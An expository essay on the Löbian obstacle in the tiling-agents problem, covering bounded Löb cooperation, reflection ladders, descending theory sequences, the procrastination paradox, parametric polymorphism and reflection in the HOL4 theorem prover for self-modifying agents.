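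FairBot with budget k cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent cooperates. Let p(k) be the statement that it cooperates with a copy of itself. PA proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all k at once, by FairBot's definition. The theorem then implies that the copies cooperate whenever k is large enough. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do. All of them answered wrongly at first or gave an invalid argument, usually because they expected each copy to wait for the other until both ran out of time.

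Critch proves that any two programs, even with different code and budgets, cooperate if each does so upon finding a proof that the other cooperates, and if both budgets exceed some threshold. Each budget must also include an allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's code.

The limit on self-trust still applies to an agent with a finite budget. Let □_f(k) p(k) mean that p(k) has a PA proof of length at most f(k). For any particular k, PA proves □_f(k) p(k) → p(k), since it can check all the proofs up to that length. But it generally cannot prove this for all k together. If p(k) is a contradiction, the general statement amounts to Con(PA).

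### Which proofs become shorter

None of the speed-up theorems guarantees that the proof an agent needs will be shorter. In the proof of the Ehrenfeucht–Mycielski theorem, the sentences with shorter proofs have the form "φ or ψ", where φ is the new axiom. An agent that wants to know whether ψ is true gains nothing from a short proof of "Con(PA) or ψ". Limited consistency statements are more natural, but few practical decisions depend on them. Pudlák notes that for strong theories, the known lower bounds on proof length concern only artificial statements. He also observes that even if P ≠ NP were shown to have no feasible proof in ZF, adding Con(ZF) might allow a short one.

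A new axiom can even make a limited agent choose worse, by shortening only the proof about a worse action. Let n be a number with a short name that is vastly larger than the agent's time limit, such as a tower of exponentials. Action 1, the default, yields 10 if PA+1 has no contradiction with fewer than n symbols, and 0 otherwise. Action 2 yields 5 if PA has no such contradiction, and 0 otherwise. An agent that reasons in PA does not have time to find a proof about either action, so it takes the default and gets 10. In PA+1 it quickly proves that action 2 yields 5, but the proof that action 1 yields 10 is still too long, so it takes action 2 and gets 5. Adding Con(PA+1) as an axiom makes the proof about action 1 short too, and the agent gets 10 again.

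## Why an agent runs out of trust in its successors

An agent that lacks the time to find a proof could build a faster agent, or rewrite itself to be faster, and leave the search to that successor. It then has to judge whether the successor's actions will serve its goal before anyone knows what those actions will be.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff modelled this decision in a 2013 paper, announced in the post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They called agents that approve successors much like themselves "tiling" agents, because the pattern repeats. Demski's *Understanding Trust* gives a more general definition, in which a set of properties tiles if an agent with them is not motivated to change them over time.

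### The successor model

The parent searches for proofs in a theory T, and the successor searches in a theory T′. Both have the same goal. If the successor does nothing, the world stays in a harmless default outcome. Safe(b) means "if the successor takes action b, it achieves the goal or leaves the default outcome in place". The successor takes an action b only if it finds a proof of Safe(b) in T′, and the parent builds the successor only if T proves ∀b Safe(b).

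1. From the successor's source code, T proves that if the successor takes action b, then □_T′ Safe(b).
2. Suppose T also proves ∀b(□_T′ Safe(b) → Safe(b)).
3. Then T proves that every action the successor takes is safe. An action it doesn't take is safe by definition, so T proves ∀b Safe(b).

Line 2 is a uniform reflection axiom for T′. A parent that has to approve successors for many kinds of goals needs such an axiom for each goal, and together these axioms amount to the soundness of T′.

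Now suppose the successor uses the parent's own theory, so that T′ is T. If T proves ∀b Safe(b), then it proves Safe(b) for each b. With line 2, T therefore proves □∀b Safe(b) → ∀b Safe(b), and by Löb's theorem it proves ∀b Safe(b). So the parent can use line 2 only if it can already prove line 2's conclusion. This can happen if the successor provably never acts, or if the parent has checked each of the successor's possible actions in advance. But a parent that could do this checking would have little reason to build a successor. MIRI's summary of *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 report by Fallenstein and Soares, similarly argues that a parent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor.

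A single dangerous action is enough to cause the problem. Suppose the successor has only one possible action, b, which would certainly wreck the goal, and takes it if and only if it finds a T′ proof that b is safe. Safe(b) then means that the successor does not take b, so it is equivalent to the statement that T′ does not prove Safe(b). This is the kind of sentence Gödel used to prove his incompleteness theorem, and PA proves that it is equivalent to Con(T′). If T′ is PA, the successor is harmless, but a parent that reasons in PA cannot prove this, while one that reasons in PA+1 can.

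*a simple model of the loebstacle* describes a game in which the obstacle arises without a separate approval step. The nth agent in a sequence can quit and get 0, explode and get −10, or continue and get 2⁻ⁿ plus whatever the next agent gets. Each agent searches for PA proofs about its options, starting with the highest payoffs. All the agents should continue, but each must be confident that its successors will not continue for a while and then explode. That confidence is hard to get in PA, even though the agent knows its successors' code and they work much as it does.

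### Down the reflection ladder

The reflection ladder gives the parent some of the axioms it needs. Rung 0 is PA, and each step up adds uniform reflection for the rung below. Along an ordinary notation, an agent at rung α can approve a successor at rung β exactly when β is less than α. It can approve a successor at a lower rung because rung α includes uniform reflection for every rung below it. It can't approve one at its own rung or higher because rung β then includes everything at rung α, so proving rung β sound would also prove rung α consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

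A parent at rung 3 can build an agent at rung 2, which can build one at rung 1, which can build one that reasons in PA. The PA agent cannot build another PA agent, but it can build weaker agents that each use only a finite fragment of PA, because PA proves reflection for each such fragment.

A parent at rung ω can build an agent at any finite rung, but it has to choose one. If it chooses rung 1,000, the chain can have at most 1,001 successors, at rungs 1,000 down to 0. Every such chain ends, but there is no maximum length for all of them, because the parent could always have chosen a higher rung.

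Each agent in a chain has a lower rung than its parent, so an infinite chain would give an infinite descending sequence of ordinals. No such sequence exists, because the ordinals are well-ordered, so every chain is finite. Goodstein sequences end for the same reason.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's stage ω corresponds to rung ω + 1 here. Their stage ω asserts, in one statement for each formula, that all the finite stages are sound. Any proof from the combined finite rungs uses finitely many axioms and so belongs to one of those rungs, which means that stage ω amounts to reflection for the combined theory. The difference between rungs ω and ω + 1 matters if the parent wants to leave the choice of rung until later, for example by building a successor that will read a number n from its surroundings and then reason at rung n. An agent at rung ω + 1 can prove that this successor is safe for every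 n, while an agent at rung ω can only approve it for each particular n.

Each successor uses a weaker theory than its parent, so it cannot prove everything its parent can. For example, an agent at rung 1 can prove Goodstein's theorem, but its successor in PA cannot. A successor may be faster than its parent or have more memory, but an agent that improves itself ought to reason at least as well afterwards.

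Starting at a higher ordinal postpones these losses but does not prevent them, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. A designer who wants more generations also has to trust a stronger theory at the start.

The same problem arises in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) add a reflection principle that lets a user infer φ from the fact that φ is provable. To justify it, they assume a large cardinal, an infinite set so large that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove it exists. They use this assumption to construct a model of the logic within itself. An extension of the method needs an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals.

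### Repairs that fail

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider several ways to let the parent approve an equally strong successor. One is to change the condition for acting so that it includes its own provability. By the diagonal lemma, there is a formula ψ with

ψ(b) ↔ Safe(b) ∨ □ψ(b).

The agent takes action b if T proves ψ(b). T proves □ψ(b) → ψ(b) directly from the definition, so the parent can accept its successor's proofs. But Löb's theorem then gives a proof of ψ(b) for every b, including unsafe actions. The parent and the successor can agree on the condition because it excludes no actions.

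Another idea is an infinite sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …, in which each theory consists of PA and reflection for the next one. No theory has to prove its own soundness, and the parent in T₀ can build a successor in T₁, which can build one in T₂, and so on forever. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff noticed that T₀ can convert its own proofs into T₁ proofs by raising every index by one. Since T₀ has reflection for T₁, it would then prove its own soundness. Löb's theorem shows directly that the whole sequence is inconsistent:

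1. Suppose PA proves that every Tₙ is inconsistent.
2. Each Tₙ includes PA, so it proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
3. By its reflection axioms, Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. So every Tₙ is inconsistent.
4. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves "if PA proves that every Tₙ is inconsistent, then every Tₙ is inconsistent".
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that every Tₙ is inconsistent. PA is sound, so this is true.

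Working constructions avoid this by attaching a condition to each reflection axiom.

A designer who trusts T is satisfied if T proves that an action is safe, or proves that it proves this, and so on. The remaining repair therefore lets the agent act if it can prove D(b), the statement that Safe(b) holds or that □ᵏSafe(b) holds for some k. If the successor has proved □ᵏSafe(b) for a particular k, the parent can add one more box and get □ᵏ⁺¹Safe(b), which satisfies the same condition. But the successor may have proved only that some such k exists, which T can do without proving □ᵏSafe(b) for any particular k. The parent then knows □D(b) but cannot infer D(b). For that inference, T would have to prove □D(b) → D(b), and Löb's theorem again allows this only if T already proves D(b).

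These failures help to specify what a solution has to do. There are four requirements, of which the last three are principles that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff name:

- The successors' theories do not fall below a fixed level of strength, however long the chain becomes.
- By the Vingean principle, the parent reasons about its successor's actions in general terms, without working out each one.
- By the tiling principle, an agent can approve successors that are much like itself.
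- By the naturalistic principle, an agent treats itself and its successors as parts of the world, and judges the building of a successor in the same way as any other action.

If each successor uses a theory lower on the reflection ladder than its parent's, the agents satisfy the Vingean principle but fail the first requirement. A parent can let its successor keep the same theory by checking all the successor's actions in advance, but this violates the Vingean principle.

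### Relying on a logic without proving it sound

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that an agent need not run out of trust in its successors. An agent that acts on proofs in a theory L already relies on L without having proved it sound. It relies on a connection between L's symbols and the world, which manipulating the symbols cannot establish. For example, a chess program whose rules omit castling may follow those rules perfectly and still reach false conclusions about the game. If every agent has to rely on its logic in this way, it can equally rely on proofs in L that another agent has found.

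A commenter on the post asks what this changes in the agent's design. If the agent's reliance on L becomes an axiom, the agent reasons in a stronger theory L′, one step up the reflection ladder, which includes the soundness of L. It can approve successors that use L but not successors that use L′, so it cannot approve a copy of itself. If the reliance stays outside the axioms, the agent proves exactly what it proved before, and the obstacle remains. The post's author replies that the parent needs only valid L-proofs from its subordinate, whatever else the subordinate believes.

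The reply works for an agent that only reports proofs, since the parent can check each proof it receives. But the parent has to approve a successor that acts for itself before that successor has found any proofs. Weaver makes the same distinction. His theory of assertibility can handle a second agent that may only think, but the problem becomes much harder if that agent may also act. He suggests that for a machine that rewrites itself, the restriction to thinking could mean that some parts of its source code are off limits.

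One could instead give the agent a rule allowing it to build any successor that acts only on L-proofs. Such an agent would approve its copies without proving them safe. The designer, who trusts L, would have good reason to install the rule. But the agent would then treat building successors as an exception to its usual standard of proof, which violates the naturalistic principle.

### Does the obstacle matter for realistic agents?

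Another objection is that a real AI system would not make decisions by formal proof at all. In MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), Fallenstein agrees that it would mostly use probabilistic reasoning, but gives two reasons to study the obstacle anyway. First, Löb's theorem belongs to a family of results about self-reference, along with Tarski's theorem and Turing's halting problem, and similar arguments affect simple kinds of probabilistic reasoning. Second, a system that rewrites itself billions of times needs a very small chance of error at each step. A billion rewrites have a 99% chance of all succeeding if the risk of error in each is one in 100 billion. Fallenstein thinks only formal proof can give such confidence about situations that nobody can test.

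Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, suggested using martingales, statistical processes whose failures are correlated, to limit the total risk over long periods. Fallenstein accepted that this allows somewhat larger risks at some steps, but argued that most steps still need extreme confidence. Proofs have a similar advantage. According to the announcement of the 2013 paper, if the axioms are true, each new proof adds no separate risk of error. A thousand rewrites justified from the same axioms therefore share a single risk that an axiom is false.

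Engineers prove many useful facts about programs without meeting the Löbian obstacle, usually by following the steps of a program they already have. A parent agent cannot do this for distant successors whose designs it cannot yet understand. It needs an argument about what follows from the way each generation approves the next.

In the discussion under the announcement, one critic objects that the logical model is only one of a vast number of possible models of a self-improving system. The critic sees no reason to expect it to be more relevant than modelling such a system as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts how it values positions. The reply is that a paper showing how one economy could build another while keeping its basic prices fixed would be interesting too. A precise model lets people state what it cannot do, and the 2013 paper uses the model to identify unsolved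 problems for agents that reason with probabilities or have limited computing power. The announcement makes a comparison with chess, saying that someone who could not explain how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power would not be ready to build a practical chess program.

This is a reasonable defence of starting with the model, but it does not show that a realistic agent would meet the obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) gives better evidence that the difficulty extends beyond arithmetic. Many models in game theory and computer science use standard logics of knowledge or belief, such as S5 and KD45. In these logics, an agent knows the consequences of what it knows, knows all the theorems of the logic, and, whenever it knows something, knows that it knows it. These conditions correspond to the derivability conditions for □. If the agent can also form sentences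 about its own knowledge or belief, Löb's theorem follows, and the logics become inconsistent. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid this.

### Slepnev's "cheating" solution

In *A cheating approach to the tiling agents problem*, Slepnev constructs an agent that seems to meet the requirements in a toy problem. The problem has a fixed number of rounds. In each round, the agent receives a program and has to state what the program returns and name a successor for the next round. The agent has time to find a PA proof of the answer, but not to run the program. The questions get harder, so the agent cannot answer them all in advance.

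Slepnev's agent A ignores the question at first. It uses PA+1 and a small number of steps to search for a program B such that the final score is provably as high as possible if every copy of A hands over its work to B. It then runs the best B it has found. One such B searches for a PA proof of the answer, gives that answer and names A as the successor.

PA+1 can prove that this B answers every question correctly. The given program returns some value, so PA proves that it returns that value. If B found a proof of a different value, PA would be inconsistent, which Con(PA) rules out. PA can prove that all copies of A choose the same B, because they choose before looking at the question. So A can prove that naming itself as successor leads to a perfect score, and its theory does not get weaker from round to round.

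This does not contradict Löb's theorem, because A never has to prove that PA+1 is sound. Each copy uses PA+1 only for one short calculation, which its predecessor can predict exactly. It does its open-ended work in PA, whose consistency A has as an axiom. A commenter generalizes the method to agents that use the soundness of PA as an axiom, provided they can simulate every use their successors make of that axiom. The commenter notes that this requirement could seriously limit self-improvement, since a better successor might use the stronger axiom in ways its parent cannot predict.

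Slepnev calls the solution cheating but cannot identify a principle that rules it out. A seems to satisfy the Vingean principle because it does not know the answers in advance. But it knows in advance how its successor will choose a successor, which is the choice that was supposed to require trust. In a later comment, Slepnev suggests that the toy problem should require real self-improvement as well as self-reproduction, but he doesn't know how to formalize this.

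### Programs that carry proofs of their changes

Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, approaches self-modification from programming language theory, where "reflection" means a program's ability to inspect and change itself. Amin proposes that every change should come with a proof. A proposer, which may be a language model, submits both, and a small trusted program called the gate checks them. In one example, the system may change how its own interpreter handles function calls, as long as programs that already work give the same results. The gate admits a change that makes the previously meaningless expression (2 3 4) mean 2 × 3 × 4. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because that would alter the results of working programs.

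Such proofs can show that a particular change has some property, such as keeping running time within a limit or preserving earlier results. They can also show that the new program will keep checking proofs before it accepts further changes, since this is a fact about its code. But to conclude that all those further changes will be good, the current program has to infer that whatever the new program's theory proves is true. If both programs use the same theory, the Löbian obstacle blocks this inference.

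*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* shows how a relative requirement, that the new program is good if the old one is, can fail. Program X accepts Y as its successor if and only if PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". A winner accepts only winners, so PA proves that if X accepts Y, then the quoted implication holds. So if PA proves that X accepts Y, it also proves the implication, and therefore X accepts Y. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that X accepts Y. This argument works for every Y, so X accepts every program, including losers.

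Amin lists the proof theory of iterated reflection among the open questions, and a companion program, *climber*, carries out one step of reflection. It starts with a simple propositional theory and lets a language model propose new axioms. The program accepts an axiom only with a Lean proof that the axiom is true under a fixed interpretation. In the main demonstration, Lean proves the starting theory sound, the program accepts reflection for it, and the enlarged theory proves that the starting theory is consistent. The starting theory doesn't prove its own consistency, but this is not an instance of Gödel's theorem, because the theory has no rules for its provability symbol.

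The theories in *climber* get stronger with each change, whereas those in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's chains get weaker. They can get stronger because Lean, rather than the current theory, approves each replacement. Lean stays the same throughout and is stronger than any theory it approves. To replace Lean itself with an equally strong checker, the system would need a proof in Lean that Lean's own logic is sound.

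## Theories that trust others as strong as themselves

On the reflection ladder, every successor reasons in a weaker theory than its parent, so every chain of successors ends. An endless sequence in which each theory simply includes reflection for the next is inconsistent. Researchers have found several ways around this, but each requires accepting a false theorem, a narrower choice of goals, a larger assumption by the designer, or the loss of some ordinary arithmetic.

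### Reflection with a condition attached

Marcello Herreshoff found a consistent version of the endless sequence. Let ψ(n) mean "no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is the standard set theory. The theory Tₙ consists of PA and, for each formula φ, the axiom

ψ(n) → ∀x(□ₙ₊₁φ(x) → φ(x)),

where □ₙ₊₁ stands for provability in Tₙ₊₁. If ZF is consistent, PA proves ψ(n) for each particular n by checking the numbers up to n. So Tₙ proves uniform reflection for Tₙ₊₁. An agent that reasons in T₀ can build one that reasons in T₁, which can build one that reasons in T₂, and so on forever.

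The theories still lose theorems along the chain, since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ does not. But their strength never drops below a fixed level, because each of them contains every theory obtained by adding reflection finitely many times. For example, every agent in the chain can prove Goodstein's theorem.

Each theory's axioms mention the next theory, so the definition never reaches a starting point. Stiennon's *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined* presents a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that such a definition still determines a single sequence. The diagonal lemma gives a sequence that satisfies the definition. To show it is unique, take two sequences that PA proves satisfy the definition, and let E be the statement that they have the same theorems at every position. Suppose PA proves E. Every theory in either sequence includes PA, so it also proves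 E and can use E to convert the axioms of one sequence into those of the other. PA therefore proves □E → E, and by Löb's theorem it proves E.

This result gives another explanation of why the sequence without conditions fails. A sequence of inconsistent theories satisfies its definition, so no other sequence does.

The proof that Herreshoff's theories are consistent begins by supposing that ZF is not:

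1. Reason in ZF and suppose that ZF is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest number that codes a contradiction. Then ψ(n) is false, so the extra axioms of Tₙ hold trivially and Tₙ has the same theorems as PA.
2. Since ψ(n − 1) is true, Tₙ₋₁ is PA with uniform reflection for PA. Tₙ₋₂ has reflection for that theory, and so on down to T₀, which is rung n of the reflection ladder. ZF proves that every finite rung is consistent.
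3. So ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent". This is equivalent to "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent".
4. Now suppose that T₀ is in fact inconsistent. ZF proves this, since it is a true Σ1 sentence. By line 3, ZF then proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem ZF is inconsistent. If ZF is consistent, T₀ is therefore consistent too.
5. If Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would prove this by calculation while also proving that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. So the consistency of T₀ carries over to T₁, then to T₂, and so on.

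In *Descending Sequences in Reflection Hierarchies*, Łełyk and Walsh (2025) credit the logician Albert Visser with a sequence of the same kind and give a similar proof.

But all these theories prove the false sentence "ZF is inconsistent". Let S be the statement "every Tₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent".

1. Suppose PA proves S. Every Tₙ includes PA, so Tₙ proves S as well. In particular, it proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves that ZF is inconsistent.
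2. By its reflection axiom, Tₙ proves "if ψ(n), then ZF is inconsistent".
3. If ψ(n) is false, ZF is inconsistent anyway. So Tₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent.
4. PA can carry out this argument for all n at once, so it proves □S → S. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S, and S is true.

Each Tₙ therefore proves that some number codes a contradiction in ZF. For each particular number 0, 1, 2 and so on, it also proves that the number does not code one, so Tₙ, though consistent, has only nonstandard models. Because Tₙ is consistent, its Π1 theorems are true, but its Σ1 theorems may be false.

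### A sound sequence for goals about what never happens

Paul Christiano and Fallenstein removed the false theorem by weakening what each theory proves about the next. In their sequence, Tₙ is PA with a single extra axiom:

ψ(n) → Con(Tₙ₊₁).

As before, Tₙ proves the condition by calculation, so it proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. The consistency proof also carries over. If ZF had a contradiction with code n, T₀ would be PA+n instead of rung n of the reflection ladder. Once we know that every Tₙ is consistent, soundness follows, because each theory's extra axiom is then true.

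The derivation of "ZF is inconsistent" no longer works. It relied on inferring this sentence from the fact that Tₙ₊₁ proves it. The sentence is Σ1, but the consistency of Tₙ₊₁ guarantees only that its Π1 theorems are true.

Fallenstein notes that the condition can refer to contradictions in T₀ itself instead of ZF. Anyone who accepts that all the theories PA+n are consistent must then accept that the sequence is consistent.

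The logician Haim Gaifman asked whether a program could list a sequence of consistent theories in which each proves the consistency of the next. As Łełyk and Walsh recount, Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay showed that it can, even if every theory must be sound.

But PA cannot prove of any such sequence that every theory in it proves the next consistent. Suppose it could, and let C be the statement "some Tₙ is consistent". Reason in PA plus C, and take a consistent Tₙ. This Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so it proves C. Since Tₙ also includes PA, PA plus C is consistent. PA plus C therefore proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent. This means PA proves that every Tₙ is inconsistent, and because PA is sound, every Tₙ is inconsistent. In a working sequence, each agent can approve its successor, but an agent that reasons in PA cannot prove in advance that every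 agent will do so.

These theories also get weaker at each step, since Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ proves, together with the consistency of Tₙ₊₁. Fallenstein measures their strength by proof-theoretic ordinals, which can't increase along the sequence. No sequence of ordinals descends forever, so from some position on they stay the same. An agent that starts there can have arbitrarily many generations of successors that are equally strong by this measure. Fallenstein conjectures that every theory in the sequence has the ordinal of PA, ε₀. This is correct if one measures a theory by the well-orderings it can prove, since adding true sentences of arithmetic does not change that measure.

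For a Π1 goal, such as "the world is never destroyed", consistency is enough. Before acting, the successor proves "if the successor takes action b, it achieves the goal". This implication is also Π1 if a finite calculation can check whether the successor takes action b. A goal with a deadline, such as "the button is pressed within 1,000 steps", is also Π1.

Consistency alone does not make a theory's proof of "the button is pressed eventually" reliable, because this goal states that a search through all future times succeeds. The successor's theory is also sound, so its proof of such a goal is reliable, but the parent can prove only that the theory is consistent.

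### A task that every agent leaves to the next

Goals of this kind cause trouble even when the parent has the missing axiom. Suppose there is one agent for each time step, and the goal is for any one of them to press a button at some point. Each agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will.

Each agent reasons as follows. The next agent will either press the button or leave it alone. If the next agent leaves it alone, that agent has proved that a later one will press it, and its proofs are reliable. Either way, some later agent will press the button. So each agent leaves the button alone, and nobody ever presses it.

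In the model that Fallenstein and Soares (2014) use in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, simple approaches either prevent an agent from justifying obviously safe rewrites of itself (the Löbian obstacle) or let it put off an important task forever (the procrastination paradox). They argue that both problems are relevant beyond this model.

Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved the corresponding theorem about theories.

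**Procrastination theorem.** Suppose a program lists a sequence of theories that extend PA, and each proves uniform reflection for the next. Then none of them has the standard numbers as a model.

The button gives a short proof:

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a formula P(n) equivalent to "Tₙ does not prove that P(m) holds for some m > n". It states that agent n presses the button.
2. Reason in Tₙ. If P(n + 1) holds, a later agent presses the button. If not, Tₙ₊₁ proves that P(m) holds for some m > n + 1, and by reflection this is true. So P(m) holds for some m > n.
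3. Every Tₙ therefore proves that a later agent presses the button. By the definition of P, P(n) is false for every ordinary number n, and PA can confirm each case by checking the proof.
4. Every model of Tₙ contains some m > n for which P(m) holds, but no ordinary number has this property. So the model is nonstandard.

In these models somebody does press the button, but at a time after 0, 1, 2 and every other ordinary number. An agent in Herreshoff's sequence is in this situation, with a valid proof that somebody will press the button, although nobody ever does.

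An agent that accepts an endless delay as success has misunderstood the task, even if something else ends the delay first. The problem therefore matters even though no real agent can pass on a task infinitely many times. The designer can avoid it by changing the goal. If there is a deadline, the last agent before it cannot rely on a later one. Shrinking the reward towards zero the longer the agents wait has a similar effect, because later agents' actions then matter less and less. More generally, the problem does not arise for goals where any failure shows up after finitely many steps. Goals that require an agent to complete a task "eventually, but no matter when" remain difficult.

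### Which descending sequences exist

The proof of the procrastination theorem uses uniform reflection only for Σ2 sentences, so that much is enough to cause the problem. P(m) is Π1 because it denies that a proof exists, which makes "P(m) holds for some m > n" Σ2. Logicians call reflection for Σ2 sentences 2-consistency, because it is equivalent to consistency with every true Π2 sentence.

As Łełyk and Walsh recall, Pakhomov and Walsh proved that no program can list a sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next. This result is sharp, because a program can list such a sequence for 1-consistency, which is reflection for Σ1 and Π2 sentences. If that sequence starts from PA, all its theories are sound.

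This helps agents because it covers more than goals about what never happens. A parent in this sequence can rely on its successor's proof that the button is eventually pressed, if a finite calculation settles whether each agent presses it. It can also rely on a proof that every request eventually gets an answer, which is a Π2 goal. It cannot rely in this way on a proof of a Σ2 goal, such as "from some time on, the temperature stays within its limits forever".

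The button problem also changes when each agent has a limit on how long it searches for proofs. "A later agent presses the button" is then a Σ1 sentence, and every theory in the sequence proves it. Since the theories prove no false Σ1 sentences, some agent does press the button. That agent must have run out of time before finding the proof that a later agent would press it.

The conditions attached to the axioms explain why the limit lies at 2-consistency. Herreshoff's condition fails if ZF has a contradiction, and the statement that ZF has one is Σ1. His reflection axioms cover Σ1 sentences, so the theories prove that the condition fails. In Christiano and Fallenstein's sequence the axioms cover only Π1 sentences, so the same argument does not work. For 1-consistency, Łełyk and Walsh use a more demanding condition. It requires every Σ1 sentence with a proof up to n in a certain strong theory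 to be true. The statement that this condition fails for some n is Σ2, so 1-consistency does not cover it.

A program can still confirm this condition whenever it holds, by searching for an example that verifies each Σ1 sentence. But the time needed grows faster than any computable function that PA can prove total, so agents far along the sequence wait a very long time for their reflection axioms. For 2-consistency, the condition would have to concern the truth of Σ2 sentences, which no program can confirm in general.

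Antonio Montalbán and Volodya Shavrukov asked whether an oracle for the halting problem would make a sequence of 2-consistent theories possible. Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on how a formula describes the sequence. The sequence is possible if the formula states which sentences are axioms of the nth theory. It is impossible if the formula instead names programs that list the axioms, and each theory has to prove that the formula names at least one program for the next position and that every program it names there lists a 2-consistent theory. They obtained similar results for 3-consistency and every higher level, with more complex formulas.

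The positive answer is of little use to an agent that inspects its successor's source code. The parent agent proves that "the theory described at position n + 1" is 2-consistent. To apply this result to its successor, it would also have to prove that the axioms in the successor's code are the ones described, which it cannot do by calculation in general.

### Parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism keeps a single theory for the whole chain. It adds to PA a symbol κ for an unspecified natural number. The resulting theory T_κ has, for each formula φ, the axiom

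κ > 0 → ∀x(□_κφ(x, κ) → φ(x, κ − 1)),

where □_κ stands for provability in T_κ itself. The axiom states that, if κ is not zero, whatever T_κ proves about κ is true of κ − 1.

We can show by induction that the theorems of T_κ are true whichever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms hold trivially, so every theorem is true. Suppose every theorem is true when κ is n. If κ is n + 1, the new axioms state only that the theorems are true when κ is n, which we have assumed. So the axioms, and therefore all the theorems, are true in this case too.

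To use the theory, an agent has to express its goal in terms of κ, for example as "the world stays safe for the next κ steps". A parent can then approve a successor that reasons in the same theory:

1. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.
2. Otherwise, the parent proves directly that the step in which it builds the successor is safe.
3. The successor acts only if T_κ proves that the world then stays safe for κ steps. By the new axiom, it does stay safe for κ − 1 steps.
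4. Together with the parent's own step, this makes κ steps.

The argument does not assume a value for κ, and T_κ is correct for every value. The world therefore stays safe at every future step. The successor can approve its own successor by the same argument, so the chain need not end.

The drawback of T_κ is a loss of strength. Adding the axiom κ = n to T_κ gives the theory at rung n of the reflection ladder. An agent that uses T_κ reasons in a way that is valid at every finite rung, including rung 0, without knowing which one it is on. So any theorem of T_κ that does not mention κ is already a theorem of PA, since any model of PA becomes a model of T_κ if we let κ be 0. T_κ proves "if κ > 0, then PA is consistent", but it does not prove that PA is consistent, so the agent leaves alone the switch that works if and only if PA is consistent.

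The designer can't fix this by adding κ > 0 as an axiom and letting the reflection axioms cover the enlarged theory, because that theory would prove its own consistency. Starting from a theory stronger than PA helps, because the agent can then prove everything that theory proves, but the axioms with κ still add no new theorems about ordinary numbers.

The goals also have to be compatible with the counter κ. No agent can prove that it will achieve the goal "the button is pressed within κ steps", because this is false when κ is 0. Parametric polymorphism avoids the procrastination paradox because it cannot express trust that somebody will finish a task at an unspecified time.

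Vanessa Kosoy tried to extend the method by letting κ stand for an ordinal from a computable notation. When κ is a natural number, an agent has to treat the chain of successors it trusts as finite. Kosoy hoped that an agent could instead verify that κ is at least ω and conclude that the chain never ends, but later found an error in the proof. The proof replaces κ by κ − 1 in the reflection axiom, which is impossible if κ is a limit ordinal such as ω, because limit ordinals have no predecessor. The agent does not know whether κ is a limit, so it cannot take this step.

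### Reflection in a theorem prover

Fallenstein and Kumar brought these ideas into a working proof checker by adding a reflection principle to HOL4. They define a copy of HOL4's logic inside HOL4 itself, and the principle carries theorems of this inner logic over to the outer logic, in which HOL4 checks proofs. The principle combines an earlier soundness theorem, which states that whatever the inner logic proves is true in all its models, with a theorem that Fallenstein and Kumar's program produces for a given sentence. The program builds a specific model in which the inner version of each object corresponds to the outer one, and proves that the sentence is true in this model exactly when it holds in the outer logic. The program has about 1,800 lines, supported by about 1,000 further lines of proofs.

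The model needs a universe of sets, which the large cardinal assumption provides. This assumption is that some uncountable collection is strongly inaccessible, meaning that it has more members than the collection of all subsets of any smaller collection and is not the union of a smaller number of smaller collections. The inner proofs cannot use this assumption, because the outer logic would then prove the consistency of its own theory. If the outer logic assumes n + 1 such cardinals of different sizes, it can accept inner proofs that assume n.

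Fallenstein and Kumar apply this to an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. If the part that checks and installs updates never changes, one use of reflection is enough. The system requires a proof that the new version is safe until the next update, and checks that the new version leaves this part unchanged. To let updates change that part too, the system needs a principle that also works inside the proofs.

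Their solution, called model polymorphism, again uses a counter. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. The system installs v only with a proof in the inner logic of

"for every t, if there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, then Safe(t, v)".

Suppose the designer has proved that the initial system is safe apart from its updates. To prove it safe for t + 1 updates, the designer must show that every version it may install is safe for t updates. The reflection principle provides this if there are t + 1 nested inaccessible cardinals. Reflection needs one extra cardinal for the extra update, and the proof for the next version can use the same principle.

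The counter remains in the designer's own reasoning about the initial system. To conclude that this system is safe for every number of updates, the designer has to assume any finite number of nested inaccessible cardinals. A Mahlo cardinal, a larger kind with a great many inaccessible cardinals below it, is more than enough. Set theorists often study this assumption, but it goes far beyond PA, and beyond ZF.

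The theorem prover Milawa, which makes no such assumptions, lets a user replace its entire proof checker, given a proof that the new one accepts only theorems the old one could also prove. The replacement may find proofs faster but never proves anything new. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest that HOL instead require a proof that the new checker is sound, which would allow it to be stronger than the old one.

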